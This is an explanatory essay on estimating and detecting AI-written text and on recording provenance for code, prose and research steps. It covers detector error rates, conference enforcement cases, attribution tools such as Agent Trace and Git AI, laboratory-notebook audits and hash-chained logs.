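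In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) study computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv. One of their methods uses the adjectives in a group of papers to estimate the share of AI text. For papers from 2020–22, the estimates were 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for other papers, nearly all of which must be error. After they used these figures to correct the estimates for later papers, the AI share was 21.4% for review papers and 14.0% for the rest.

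When error rates differ between groups, as they do here between review papers and other papers, each group needs its own correction. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate separate false positive rates for different languages, kinds of website and text lengths. They use pages from before 2022 as a control and allow the error rates to shift afterwards. They estimate that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9–24.4% that includes the uncertainty about the detectors' errors.

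These estimates depend on what counts as AI text. Pangram's developer announced that AI had fully written 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another machine learning conference. Saha and colleagues argue that this figure probably includes many reviews with both human and AI contributions, because Pangram labeled as "AI" more than 90% of reviews that a model had expanded from a person's points. Elazar and Antoniak's estimates for computer science review papers in 2025 also differ by method, at 28% with the corrected adjective method and 43% with Pangram.

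### Conferences and universities that acted on scores

The most detailed account of enforcement is NeurIPS (2026), *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*. The track, which publishes arguments instead of experiments, allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. Its chairs split each of about 970 papers into windows of roughly 100 words and used Pangram to find the share of windows that looked AI-written. They rejected 178 papers without a normal right of appeal:

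| Share of windows flagged | Other evidence required | Papers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 |
| 80% or more | The author had submitted several solo papers, or one of the authors had another rejection | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors declared no AI use, or made no declaration | 22 |

Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90%, and their authors had to supply a version history as evidence, with three checkpoints: the paper before they used AI, just after the most substantial AI edits, and in its final version. They also had to show that the AI edits added no new substance and that people had checked the result.

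The high thresholds were a sensible precaution. The chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, and it flagged fewer than half of the windows in each one. This is good evidence that authors who used no AI were fairly safe from being wrongly flagged, because testing whole papers captures any repeated errors caused by an author's style.

There is less evidence about authors who used AI only for permitted copy-editing. The chairs tested each kind of editing on ten short passages, and Pangram flagged none of the passages with permitted edits. Zero false flags in ten passages is still compatible with a true false-flag rate as high as 26%. Saha and colleagues note that their 3% false-flag rate for polished reviews doesn't contradict the rejections, because it applies to single windows of text and a paper has many, but that an author's style could cause errors across windows.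 Neither group has tested whole papers that a model only polished.

Some of the "other evidence" is also less independent than it looks. If an author's style triggers false flags, it will do so in all their papers, so a second rejected paper adds little. An author who truthfully declared no AI use could have a paper rejected at a score of 50% instead of 90%. The authors with the highest scores, who had the most to explain, had no normal way to show their drafts.

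Another conference, ICML 2026, avoided general-purpose detectors. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid marks in the submitted papers that would usually carry over into a review if the reviewer gave the paper to a model. They found 795 reviews containing the marks by people who had agreed to use no AI, had a person check each one, and rejected 497 papers that these reviewers had submitted. They put the chance of even one false flag at 0.0001. The method catches only careless users, but like a watermark, its false positive rate doesn't depend on anyone's writing style.

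At Adelphi University in New York, a professor reported a student after Turnitin's detector gave an essay a score of 100%. The student, who is autistic, denied using AI to write it and submitted results from two other detectors indicating that a person had written it. In January 2026 a court annulled the university's finding. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, the judge, Marber (2026), held that the university had ignored the student's evidence, had not let the student consult an adviser, and had given the appeal to the same official who made the original decision. An email from the professor had also undermined the accusation.

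The court didn't rule on whether detectors work, and the student's two detector results were also weak evidence. Detectors often disagree like this. In the study of abstracts, Pangram and GPTZero agreed with a kappa of only about 0.5.

A score is also hard for an accused author to rebut. A plagiarism checker can show the passage somebody copied, but a detector provides no comparable evidence, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes. At Australian Catholic University, which recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, officials asked accused students for their notes and entire internet search histories, according to Futurism's *Witch Hunt*. The university told reporters that the figures were substantially overstated and that it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals, according to WDEF's *University Wrongly Accused Students Of AI Cheating Using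 Flawed AI Detection Software*. It stopped using the detector in March 2025.

### Using a score to ask for records

These problems come mostly from treating a score as a verdict. A score can still help in deciding whom to ask for more information.

In the second row of the first table, where models wrote 2% of the texts, an editor who rejected every flagged paper would wrongly reject about 10 papers. An editor who instead asked the 28 flagged authors for their drafts would reach 18 of the 20 who had submitted model-written papers, and the other 10 could clear themselves. Asking 28 authors is also far less work than asking all 1,000. Karr and colleagues likewise recommend pairing any flag with the drafting history and the author's own explanation.

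Records sometimes clear people. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* describes a university that had not properly considered a student's essay planning and preparation. After a student complaints body upheld the student's complaint, the university reconsidered and found no misconduct.

Asking authors for records of their work is fair only if they know in advance what to keep and the editor asks before deciding. The editor should also request only records closely tied to the work, which excludes search histories. An author without drafts isn't necessarily guilty, so the editor might talk to them about the paper instead. Schnell points out that an editor can base each question on the previous answer, while a detector has only the finished text. Good answers would show that the author understands the argument, but not that they wrote the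 sentences.

It would help to also ask a few randomly chosen unflagged authors. Otherwise the editor won't learn how many model-written papers the detector misses.

A screen like this is useful only while most authors write without AI. If agents draft nearly every paper in a field, the detector will flag nearly every paper, and the editor could just as well question every author without running it.

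For research papers, the most useful records may be those of the research rather than the writing. Wang Jingxuan (2026), in *China Youth Daily*, interviewed an editor at a Chinese journal who treats detector results only as a reference. When something looks suspicious, the journal asks the authors for their raw data, images and analysis code, and a statement of how they used AI. In the invented case, the faulty line would appear in the code but not in the drafts.

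## Recording who wrote each line as it is written

Coding tools can now automatically keep some of the records an editor might ask for, by noting who or what wrote each line as it is written. This avoids having to guess authorship from style, which works badly for code. But these tools depend on AI agents to report their own edits, and they can lose the information when people later reorganise the code.

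### What version control leaves out

Most programmers keep their code in Git, a version control program that stores a project's history as a series of *commits*. Each commit is a saved set of changes with a date, a message and an author's name. The command `git blame` lists the last commit that changed each line of a file, along with that commit's author.

Git normally takes the author's name from the settings on the computer, so an agent running on the researcher's laptop will usually commit under her name. `git blame` would then name her as the author of the line that skips empty replies. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) points out that the command can show that a line changed, but not whether a human, an AI or both changed it.

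Careful committing only partly solves this. Programmers who took part in *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) had trouble telling their own code from AI code even before they committed it. One found it annoying when an agent's lines appeared among their own unsaved work. Once human and AI code are in the same commit, Git has no information to separate them.

### Labels on commits

The simplest remedy is to name the agent in the commit. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), agents that do this usually leave the user as the main author and add a line beginning "Co-authored-by:", called a *trailer*, to the end of the commit message. Less often, the agent is listed as the main author.

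Researchers can search for these labels on a large scale. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counted 1,127,201 public commits by GitHub Copilot's agent and 850,157 by Claude Code. It treats the second figure as a lower bound.

Labels also seem to help reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which 28 developers were unreliable at recognising machine-generated code. When told that a model had generated the code, they checked it more and repaired it better.

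However, labels are voluntary, and a project can leave most of them out without anyone trying to hide AI use. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote all 126,367 lines of a computer-checked proof. Yet only 788 of the project's 2,778 commits, or 28.4%, carried any sign of AI. Of these, 464 came from accounts named after agents, and the other 324 named an agent as co-author. In the early months, agents ran on the developers' own computers and used the developers' Git settings.

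Anyone who assumed unlabeled commits were human work would have credited people with the other 1,990. This is one project, and coverage is probably better where developers set up the labels from the start. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects, used a safer rule for the students' written specifications. It counted a specification as human only if its commit carried the trailer "Agent: none". If the commit had neither that trailer nor a named agent, the study counted the specification as undeclared.

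A label also covers a whole commit, so if an agent writes 400 lines and the researcher corrects one before committing, the label can't show which one. This may matter less often than it seems, because in most of the real coding sessions collected in *SWE-chat* (2026), the agent wrote either all of the code or none. But a commit can combine several sessions, and attribution is hard in sessions where both the agent and the researcher wrote code.

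### Agent Trace

*Agent Trace* (2026), from the coding editor maker Cursor, is a proposed standard format for recording AI contributions by line. Its other backers include Google's coding agent Jules and the agent developer Cognition, according to con/serve's *Git AI*, a guide that covers research software. The proposal is still a draft, and its sample records break its own rule for version numbers, which allows "0.1" but not "0.1.0".

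A simplified record for the invented case might contain:

    file:          count_refusals.py
    revision:      the commit this record describes
    conversation:  a link to the session with the agent
    contributor:   ai, with the name of the model
    lines:         1–20
    content hash:  9c41e07b

One record can cover several files, each with several conversations, and each conversation can have several ranges of lines.

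Line numbers change whenever somebody adds a line higher up, so the recorded numbers refer to the file at the recorded revision. To find out who wrote a line in the current file, a reader uses `git blame` to find the commit that last changed it, finds the record for that commit, and looks for the range that contains the line. The format doesn't require a revision, though, and this lookup fails without one.

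The *content hash* is a short code calculated from the text in the range. Identical text always gives the same hash, so a tool can recognise the 20 lines if somebody moves them to another file. But changing a single character will almost certainly change the hash, and the tool can then no longer use it to match any of the 20 lines.

The format can label the contributor as "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown". "Mixed" covers both AI text that a person edited and human text that an AI edited. Detectors often confuse these two cases, but a tool that records edits as they happen could distinguish them, so separate labels would be better.

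*Agent Trace* also has a gap in how it records deletions. It counts a deletion as a contribution, but a range can only point to lines that still exist. If an agent had caused the wrong number by deleting a check for empty replies, there would be no line to attribute to the agent.

The link to the conversation may be the most useful part of the record for explaining an error, because it could show what the researcher asked for. But the link is optional, and its usefulness depends on how much of the conversation was saved. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) found that, in a scientific software project, AI-written summaries of session logs shortened or obscured the agent's decisions. Even a complete prompt can be uninformative. In *Tracybot*, Albu, Rosa and colleagues (2026) give the example of "go ahead", which makes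 sense only with the plan that came before it. Their tool therefore stores the planning messages along with the final instruction.

According to Cursor, the format isn't meant to track legal ownership or copyright, identify the training data behind a model's output, assess the quality of a contribution, or require a particular interface. It also leaves the storage of records, and what happens to them when people rewrite a project's history, to each tool.

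### Git AI

Git AI is an open-source program that fills in many of those details. It works in three steps:

1. Immediately before an agent edits a file, Git AI saves a *checkpoint*, so that earlier changes don't get credited to the agent. Immediately after the edit, it saves another and marks the new lines as the agent's, with the model and the session.
2. When somebody commits, Git AI combines the checkpoints into a list of line ranges for each session.
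3. It attaches this list to the commit as a *git note*, a piece of text that Git stores alongside a commit without changing it.

A note belongs to one commit, but programmers often replace their commits, for example by *squashing* several into one to keep the history short. The new commit has no note, so Git AI works out which of the old attributions still apply and writes a new note, usually within a tenth of a second.

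Version 1.0 of Git AI assumed that a person had made any change since the last checkpoint, so an agent's unrecorded edit looked like human work. Git AI's *What is untracked code?* explains the three categories that the program now uses. Agents report the known AI lines, an extension in the person's editor reports the known human lines, and all other lines are "untracked".

Code labeled "known human" may still come from an AI. If the researcher copies code from a chatbot in her browser and pastes it into her editor, the extension will presumably report it as hers, since the label shows only that the code arrived through her editor.

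### One company's tool for measuring every company's agents

In September, Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026) reported that OpenAI had hired Git AI's founders to help show that its coding agent, Codex, is worth the money. Git AI's website now describes it as part of OpenAI. In November OpenAI announced that it would also buy Pierre, a company that makes tools for storing and reviewing code.

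The founders designed Git AI to work with every company's agents, and it still lists Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor and many others as supported. But OpenAI now controls Git AI, whose statistics compare Codex with its competitors, including on how much of each agent's code survives review. This gives OpenAI a reason to care about the results, though it isn't evidence that Git AI favours Codex.

Slow maintenance may be a bigger risk than deliberate bias. When an agent's developer renames one of its editing tools, Git AI may stop recognising the agent's edits. Git AI's *Changelog* reports that AI edits silently became untracked in this way with versions of Copilot, Codex and Cursor. If repairs for a competitor's agent took a month longer than repairs for Codex, that agent would seem to write less of the code, even if nobody intended that.

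The open source code offers some protection because outsiders can inspect and copy it, and they can also read the notes without OpenAI's help. For research, the change of owner matters most when someone compares models or when OpenAI reports how much of its own work its agents do, and less when a reader wants to know which session produced one faulty line.

### Following 20 lines through three changes

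Suppose the researcher works on a *branch*, a separate copy of the history where she can try things out, and makes every commit under her own name.

1. An agent writes a 20-line function. The commit carries a label naming the agent.
2. She changes 3 of the lines and commits them without a label.
3. She runs a formatter, which changes the layout of 10 of the agent's remaining 17 lines, and commits again without a label.
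4. She squashes the three commits into one and adds it to the main history.

The table shows how each record would attribute the 20 lines. The second column is based on using `git blame` to find the last commit that changed each line, then checking whether that commit has a label.

| After | `git blame` alone | `git blame` with labels | Agent Trace | Git AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes 20 lines | Researcher 20 | Agent 20 | AI 20 | AI 20 |
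| She changes 3 lines | Researcher 20 | Agent 17, unlabelled 3 | AI 17, no record 3 | AI 17, human 3 |
| The formatter changes 10 lines | Researcher 20 | Agent 7, unlabelled 13 | AI 7, no record 13 | AI 17, human 3 |
| She squashes the commits | Researcher 20 | Agent 20 or unlabelled 20 | No record 20 | AI 17, human 3 |

Labels record authorship poorly in this case. After the formatter runs, most of the agent's lines appear to have no AI involvement, although their logic hasn't changed. After the squash, her three lines also appear to be the agent's if the new commit message keeps the label. If the message omits it, no trace of the agent remains.

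The Agent Trace column is based on a simple tool that writes a record only when an agent makes an edit. The content hash wouldn't help, because it covered all 20 lines and stopped matching when she changed three of them. A more thorough tool could write a new record for every commit, label her three lines "mixed" and keep the other 17 labeled AI. The draft allows both approaches, so two tools that follow it could attribute the same file differently.

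Git AI's column shows the results expected from its documentation, which depend on two conditions. The researcher needs the extension in her editor, or her three lines may be untracked. She also needs to squash the commits on her own computer. If she instead uses the button on a site such as GitHub, the attribution survives only if her team has installed an additional component.

Even then, "human 3" could mean that she rewrote the lines completely or corrected one character in each. Tracybot instead leaves a line labelled as AI after small human edits. It compares the old and new versions of each changed block using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on how many runs of one to four tokens they share. If the score is above 0.75, it keeps the label.

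Suppose she changes one number in the middle of a 20-token line, from 0.5 to 0.05. The shares of matching runs are 19/20, 17/19, 15/18 and 13/17, and BLEU is their geometric mean:

(0.950 × 0.895 × 0.833 × 0.765)^(1/4) ≈ 0.86

So the line is still attributed to the agent, although she chose the number, which might change the result. Git AI's rule has the opposite problem, since it would credit her with the whole line. It is probably best to keep the line's history. Tracybot stores the earlier conversations that affected a line, and Git AI can record which AI lines a person overrode.

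### How accurate the records are

No published test seems to measure how accurately Git AI, or any tool that uses Agent Trace, attributes lines. Someone could run a basic test without much difficulty by scripting a series of human and agent edits, including formatting and squashes, and comparing the tool's attributions with the script. Git AI's developers automatically run random sequences of history changes to catch lost attributions, but their documentation doesn't give an error rate.

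Git AI is known to lose attribution when somebody renames a file with `git mv` or rewrites a project's history in bulk. *Attribution coverage and better prompt telemetry* (Git AI, 2026) announced a fix in April for a bug that could credit people with lines that agents had written between other AI edits. Several teams later found that squashes and similar operations had dropped attribution notes or attached them wrongly. In projects with about 1,000 commits an hour, some users' notes never reached the shared copy.

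Most of these failures make AI-written lines look human-written or leave them unlabeled. So until someone measures the errors, a reported AI share is more likely to be too low than too high.

Albu and colleagues evaluated Tracybot by asking 24 people for their opinions on screenshots of five situations. In four of the situations, more than 83% agreed with Tracybot's attribution. None of the participants had used the tool, and 19 had no more than two years of professional experience. Some objected that the labels "human" and "agent" were too simple for code that a model wrote and a person later modified.

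The 28.4% for commit labels is therefore the most useful figure so far, but Lu, Deng and colleagues could calculate it only because they already knew that models had written everything. In an ordinary project, nobody knows beforehand how much models wrote. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that a replication study couldn't estimate how much code agents had written beyond the labelled commits.

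### Recording how prose is written

A log of the writing process does for prose roughly what Git AI does for code. The editor saves each insertion and deletion with its time and position, and notes whether the writer typed the text, pasted it or accepted it from a model. In the most detailed logs, every keystroke is a separate event. A log for one sentence of the invented paper might contain:

| Time | Event |
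|---|---|
| 10:02 | Typed: "We left out three replies because they were broken" |
| 10:05 | Accepted from a model: "left out" becomes "excluded" and "broken" becomes "corrupted" |
| 10:06 | Typed: "corrupted" becomes "empty" |

The finished sentence is "We excluded three replies because they were empty". The log shows that the researcher wrote "because" at the start, the model wrote "excluded", and the researcher made the last change to the meaning.

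Tracked changes in a word processor are a less detailed version of this. They show insertions and deletions under an account name, so they have the same weakness as `git blame` if an agent works through the researcher's account. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) proposes recording an agent's edits through annotations in the document, which would at least connect a change to a request.

The most obvious gap is retyping. If the researcher reads a model's paragraph on her phone and types it into her paper, the log will show that she typed every word. Steady typing with few corrections might suggest copying, but she would type much the same way if she were copying her own handwritten notes. She could also add pauses and mistakes on purpose. Pasted text is ambiguous too, because it may come from a chatbot or from one of her old drafts.

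Even a complete log is weak evidence about the ideas, because a writer may type out from memory an argument that a model supplied.

Detailed logs also greatly reduce the writer's privacy. They contain everything she deleted, such as a rude remark about a reviewer or the name of a participant in a study. They show when she worked, how long she paused and how often she corrected herself, which could reveal a disability or difficulty with the language. An employer could use the same log to measure her productivity.

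Records for code capture less about how people type, and Git AI advertises that it has no keylogger. But conversations with an agent can be as revealing as keystrokes, and some participants in the Tracybot study worried that companies would use such records to monitor developers. Git AI lets only the person who created a session read its raw transcript, though team leaders can see their team's usage statistics.

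A journal could reduce the burden by asking authors to keep the log themselves and release only the parts about a disputed passage. The journal would then have to trust that they hadn't altered the log, unless it is stored in a way that reveals tampering.

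## Recording research steps so that they can be traced

A record of who typed each line would help a reader of the invented paper only after they had found the faulty line. To trace the published drop of 31% to that line, the reader needs to know which program and version produced the number, from which data and with which settings. A research record therefore has to cover whole steps, including the claims people drew from the results and who approved them.

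### The chain behind one number

PROV, W3C's model of provenance, describes such steps in terms of entities, activities and agents. This is the chain for the invented paper, going backwards from the published sentence:

    "Refusals fell by 31%"                      entity
      revising the draft                        activity, by the researcher
        first draft of the results              entity
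          writing the draft                     activity, by a writing agent
            counts: old 100, new 69             entity
              running the program               activity, by the coding agent
                count_refusals.py, version 3    entity
                1,000 saved replies             entity

Each activity generated the entity above it and used whatever is listed below it. PROV can also represent one agent acting on behalf of another, which would link the coding agent to the researcher.

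With this chain, the reader who counted 81 refusals could have rerun the same program on the same replies. That is much better than sending the requests again, because the chatbot might answer differently or its developer might have withdrawn it.

But the claim is still wrong, even though every link in the chain is correct. The program did produce 69, but nothing in the chain compares the program with the paper's definition of a refusal. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that PROV records what a system ran but not why a claim is right.

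PROV also has no standard terms to distinguish a spelling correction from help with the ideas because, as *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* notes, it is deliberately general. A step recorded as "revising the draft" could therefore be anything from moving a comma to changing the finding.

### Naming the kind of contribution

CRediT, a list of contributor roles, has terms for 14 kinds of work: conceptualization, methodology, software, validation, formal analysis, investigation, resources, data curation, writing the original draft, reviewing and editing, visualization, supervision, project administration and funding acquisition. It came into use in 2015 and became a US national standard in 2022, according to NISO's *CRediT* page. Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy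 (CRediT)* that 22.5% of the research papers with full text in one large database used it in 2024.

A single decision can fit several CRediT roles. Going by the example tasks that Hosseini and colleagues list, skipping the empty replies could be data curation (cleaning data), methodology (choosing how to measure something) or software. The agent that reran the program and missed the error would get credit for "validation". If CRediT covered models, a model that translated a scientist's finished argument would share the role of "writing the original draft" with the scientist, because that role includes substantive translation.

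The roles have not changed since 2015. Hosseini and colleagues, who include members of the committee in charge of the roles, write that a revision would need coordination and resources that are currently unavailable. They also worry that a longer list would be harder to use across disciplines.

In *CreditMap*, Bansal and Gangwani add nine roles for AI contributions and combine them with PROV. Their software intercepts calls to language models and adds each one to a ledger, which takes less than a tenth of a millisecond per event. They evaluated it in three studies.

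In 45 recorded sessions, CreditMap captured an average of 6.7 different roles per session, compared with 4.7 for CRediT. Converting the CreditMap records to CRediT lost an average of 3.0 distinctions. This is weak evidence for the new roles, because CreditMap has 23 roles to CRediT's 14, and a longer list will nearly always yield more roles, whether or not the extra labels are correct or useful.

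The second study used 250 questions about provenance with known answers:

| Record available | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Full CreditMap ledger | 94% |
| Roles and timeline | 72% |
| Roles only | 68% |
| CRediT roles | 18% |
| A yes-or-no statement of AI use | 0% |

The score of 0% suggests that the questions required details that a yes-or-no statement never contains, so it is unsurprising that the full ledger scored higher. The comparison within CreditMap is more useful. Adding a timeline to the roles raised the score by only 4 points, while adding the rest of the ledger raised it by another 22. A harder test would use questions from real disputes and ledgers with gaps in them.

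The third study tested whether reviewers find the ledger fair and trustworthy, using four language models in place of human reviewers, with a total sample of 192. CreditMap raised their ratings of fairness by 3.31 standard deviations and of trust by 0.55. The fairness effect is far larger than is usual in experiments on people's opinions, and may only mean that the models recognised what the ledger was for. Bansal and Gangwani call the smaller effects on rigour, reproducibility and overall recommendation (0.24 to 0.43) exploratory until someone repeats the study with people.

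Systems that carry out a whole project can more easily record who did what, because every step passes through them. *OmniScientist* (2025) records which person or agent contributed each idea, dataset and result. *Clarus* (2026) also calculates each contributor's share of the credit, though these shares have the same problems as any others of this kind.

### What went wrong in one laboratory's notebook

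The best evidence on how well these records work in daily use comes from a materials laboratory. In *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, Penkov and Shen (2026) examined seven months of entries, from March to October 2026, in a notebook program called APS ELN. Seven people and several language-model agents saved 7,710 changes, 26% of them through the agents' interface. The agents typically saved something every second or two, and the people every 9 to 23 seconds.

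The notebook logged the time, account and type of each change, and marked changes made through the agents' interface. It stored measurement files under the sample they belonged to, but had no field for recording which file an entered number came from.

Penkov and Shen traced eight studies from the sample to the stored numbers. People had recorded six of these studies and typed in 26 values. The notebook's software can read measurement files, so they compared each value with what the software extracted from the attached files:

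- 13 values matched.
- 4 values differed from the software's result for the same quantity.
- 9 values had no counterpart, because the software didn't extract that quantity from any attached file.

A stored value can differ from the value in its file for reasons other than a typing error. In one study, the stored hardness was 14.1 gigapascals, but the software read 8.97 from the file. Somebody might have changed the file, updated the software or measured a different set of points. Nobody could tell from the notebook which explanation was right, because it didn't record the software version and 62% of its files had no hash, a short code that would reveal a change.

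Other problems were clearly errors. One coating had a recorded thickness of 319.4 metres (presumably nanometres). Two contradictory pairs of hardness and stiffness values were recorded side by side, with nothing to show which was current. In another study, the notebook contained two fitted curves for the same measurement. One was labelled with a different sample's code, and there was no record of which curve the researchers had accepted.

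Agents recorded the other two studies and made a different mistake. They named the source file for every number they reported, and the ones that Penkov and Shen checked were correct. But they wrote all this in free text and put none of their results in the table of values, so no program could check them.

The redesigned notebook stores a source with every number. For a number from a measurement file, the source is the file, the name and version of the software that read it, and any selection the user made. For a calculated number, it is the formula and its inputs. Numbers typed in by hand get the label "manual", and numbers without a source get "unknown". A checking program can then extract each number again and flag any that have changed.

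The stored selections can greatly affect a result. For example, the measured thickness of one coating depends on which two rectangles of a surface map the user compares. The recorded thickness from one map was 358 nanometres, but other placements of the rectangles gave values from 230 to 770. The notebook now stores the rectangles, so a reader can repeat the measurement or try other placements, but it has no field for why the user chose them.

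Penkov and Shen tested the new design on two more studies, in which agents stored 46 values. All 46 passed the notebook's own check. A separate program that worked directly from the raw files reproduced 44 of them closely and came within 4% and 10% of the other two.

This is good evidence that the new links work, but it doesn't show that agents keep better records than people. The agents in the test had instructions to take every number from the software or a formula, while the people in the earlier studies used a notebook that couldn't store a link. Nobody has yet measured what people do with the new version over months of ordinary work. The checks compare each number only with its file, so they wouldn't catch an error from a badly calibrated instrument.

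Two other facts affect how much to trust the audit. Penkov owns the company that makes the notebook, and a language-model agent matched the 26 values, although Penkov then checked every row against the records.

### Packaging the work or linking each claim

Records that other people can inspect have two main designs. One puts everything from a project into a package, and the other links each claim in the paper to the evidence for it.

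A *research object* is a package of data, code and results. The RO-Crate standard adds a machine-readable description of the files and how they relate. In *Inspectable AI for Science*, Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026) propose packaging records of AI use in the same way. Their package contains the model's name and version, its settings, the prompts, the outputs and the changes people made afterwards. A one-page card summarises the package.

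They demonstrate the idea on a literature review. A researcher reads the papers and writes structured notes on each one, and a small open model turns the notes into a draft. Under the prompt, the model may not add sources and must mark any claim that the notes don't support. The researcher then checks the draft. A reader who opens the package can see that the judgments about each paper came from the researcher's notes. No detector could have established this from the finished text.

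This is a single demonstration on one part of a paper, and Binkyte and colleagues present it as a proposal. Readers also have to search a package themselves. In the invented case, they would have to work out which parts of the program, the replies and perhaps a thousand messages between agents mattered for the 31%.

Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, start from the claim instead. Their design, from Argonne National Laboratory, gives every important claim its own identifier and record. One of their examples works like this:

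1. An agent writes a draft that reports a score of 87.4.
2. A program extracts this claim from the draft and gives it an identifier.
3. The record links the claim to the results of a particular run, and to the exact place where the score should be.
4. A checker reads the score there, finds 84.7 and records a failure, along with its own version number.

The failed check stays in the log even after somebody corrects the draft. A reader can list all the claims that failed a check or have no evidence, without reading the messages.

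This check would miss the invented error, however, because the claim that refusals fell by 31% links to a results file with the counts 100 and 69, which match the claim. To catch the error, the record would need a second claim, "we counted an empty reply as a refusal", linked to the program, and a checker would have to compare that sentence with the code. Rasheed and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in a study by The AI Scientist. The plan was to test several settings of a validation procedure. Later changes to the code left only one, but the paper still described them all.

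Rasheed and colleagues also suggest four ways to measure the quality of a set of claim records. *Coverage* is the share of claims that a reader can trace to a source, and *soundness* is the share of cited sources that support their claim. With the two claims above, the invented paper would have 100% coverage (2/2) but 50% soundness (1/2). The other two measures are the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses and the time an expert needs to check a claim.

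Coverage is much easier to calculate than soundness, because a program can count links without understanding them. So I expect developers to report high coverage first, but high coverage is only weak evidence that the claims are true.

The two designs work better together. Yin and colleagues intend their log to run during the project and to export its results to PROV and RO-Crate at the end. They haven't settled how small a claim should be. Keeping a record for every sentence would be a burden, but keeping one for only the main result would have left out the definition of a refusal. They also haven't tested whether reviewers find errors faster with these records.

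Each approval should also be linked to the version that was approved. If a researcher approves a draft and an agent then rewrites the main finding, the log contains a genuine approval, but for different words. In *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a permit that is valid for one exact version and can be used only once, so any change to the meaning requires a new approval. They have checked the rules in computer models but not in real publishing.

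An approval can be wrong even when it is tied to the exact version that was checked. Tiltack and colleagues cite a study in which an automatic checker accepted 291 of 302 answers labelled as unsupported. Recording the exact version of each answer would not have corrected those mistakes.

### Three entries in a hash chain

These records are only useful if nobody can secretly change them after an error comes to light. A single hash reveals a change to a file unless the person who changed the file also replaced the hash. A *hash chain* makes that replacement harder by using the previous entry's hash to calculate each new one.

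Real systems use a hash such as SHA-256, but a toy version is easier to follow. Multiply the previous code by 7, add the number in the new entry, and keep the last three digits:

| Entry | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan: send 500 requests | 0 × 7 + 500 = 500 | 500 |
| 2. Result: 69 refusals | 500 × 7 + 69 = 3,569 | 569 |
| 3. Researcher approves draft 3 | 569 × 7 + 3 = 3,986 | 986 |

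Suppose someone later changes 69 to 81 to make it look as if the program had been right all along. Entry 2 now gives 3,581, so its code should be 581, but the recorded code is 569. The forger can replace that code too, but entry 3 then gives 581 × 7 + 3 = 4,070, so its code should be 070, and the recorded code is 986.

If the forger also replaces this code, the whole log is consistent again. The chain alone therefore offers little protection against a person who controls the entire log. It works only if somebody else knows that the last code used to be 986.

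A *digital signature* helps protect against forgery by other people. The researcher signs the code 986 with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone without the secret key can't sign 070 in her name, but the researcher could still sign it herself.

An *outside timestamp* closes this gap. She sends the code to an independent service, which adds the date and signs both. The service needs only the code, so she doesn't have to share any of the research. She could also submit the code to a public log that allows only additions. Internet standards for such logs already exist. After that, even she can't change the result to 81 without creating a mismatch.

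Together, these methods prove that the three entries existed by the date of the timestamp, that nobody has altered, removed or reordered them since, and that someone with the researcher's key signed them. They prove nothing about entries added after the last timestamp, which she could still rewrite. They also can't deal with several more basic problems:

- An entry can be false from the start. A chain would have protected the thickness of 319.4 metres as securely as any correct value.
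- An entry can be missing. If the researcher tries eight analyses and logs one, the chain will be intact. Timestamping the plan before the run helps only if she hasn't already looked at the results.
- The work can happen outside the system. CreditMap's software records calls to a model that pass through it, so a conversation on the researcher's phone would leave no entry.
- The signer may not be who it seems. An agent with access to the researcher's key can sign in her name, just as it can commit code under her name.

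Signed labels have the same limits. *ClawXiv* (2026), a design for archiving papers by people and AI systems, stores a signed list of the files' hashes and a statement of whether each author is a human, an AI or an organisation. The signature would show who made the statement but not whether it is true. *AICID* (2026) proposes linking every AI author's identifier to a verified person, so that readers would at least have someone to ask.

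Missing log entries are probably the most serious problem for research, because leaving out an unwelcome result is easier than forging one. The most promising remedy is a second record that the researcher doesn't control. For example, a model provider's bill might list eight long runs where the log has only one.

### What to keep, and what to keep private

Recording everything is rarely practical. Binkyte and colleagues suggest recording the uses of AI that materially influenced the reported results and leaving out exploratory ones. But the person who decides what is material may be the one who ran eight analyses and discarded seven, and the importance of those seven becomes clear only when somebody compares them with the one reported. It would be safer to keep at least a short entry for every run that tested the paper's main claim, including failed runs, and to record conversations about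 wording less thoroughly.

Yin and colleagues propose something similar, with identifiers and hashes for most items and full links to evidence for selected claims. In the invented case, the essential items are small: 1,000 replies, one short program, its settings and the instructions to the agent. The replies matter most, because it may be impossible to regenerate them.

The records should last at least as long as people rely on the paper, which may be longer than the software lasts. The laboratory that Penkov and Shen studied replaced its previous notebook after about five years. The old notebook holds the experiments behind three published papers but doesn't explicitly link the samples to those papers. The laboratory moved only some of its results to the new system. Hashes, version numbers and approvals take up so little space that there is no good reason to delete them. Large files and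 private conversations could have a fixed expiry date, which everyone involved should know in advance.

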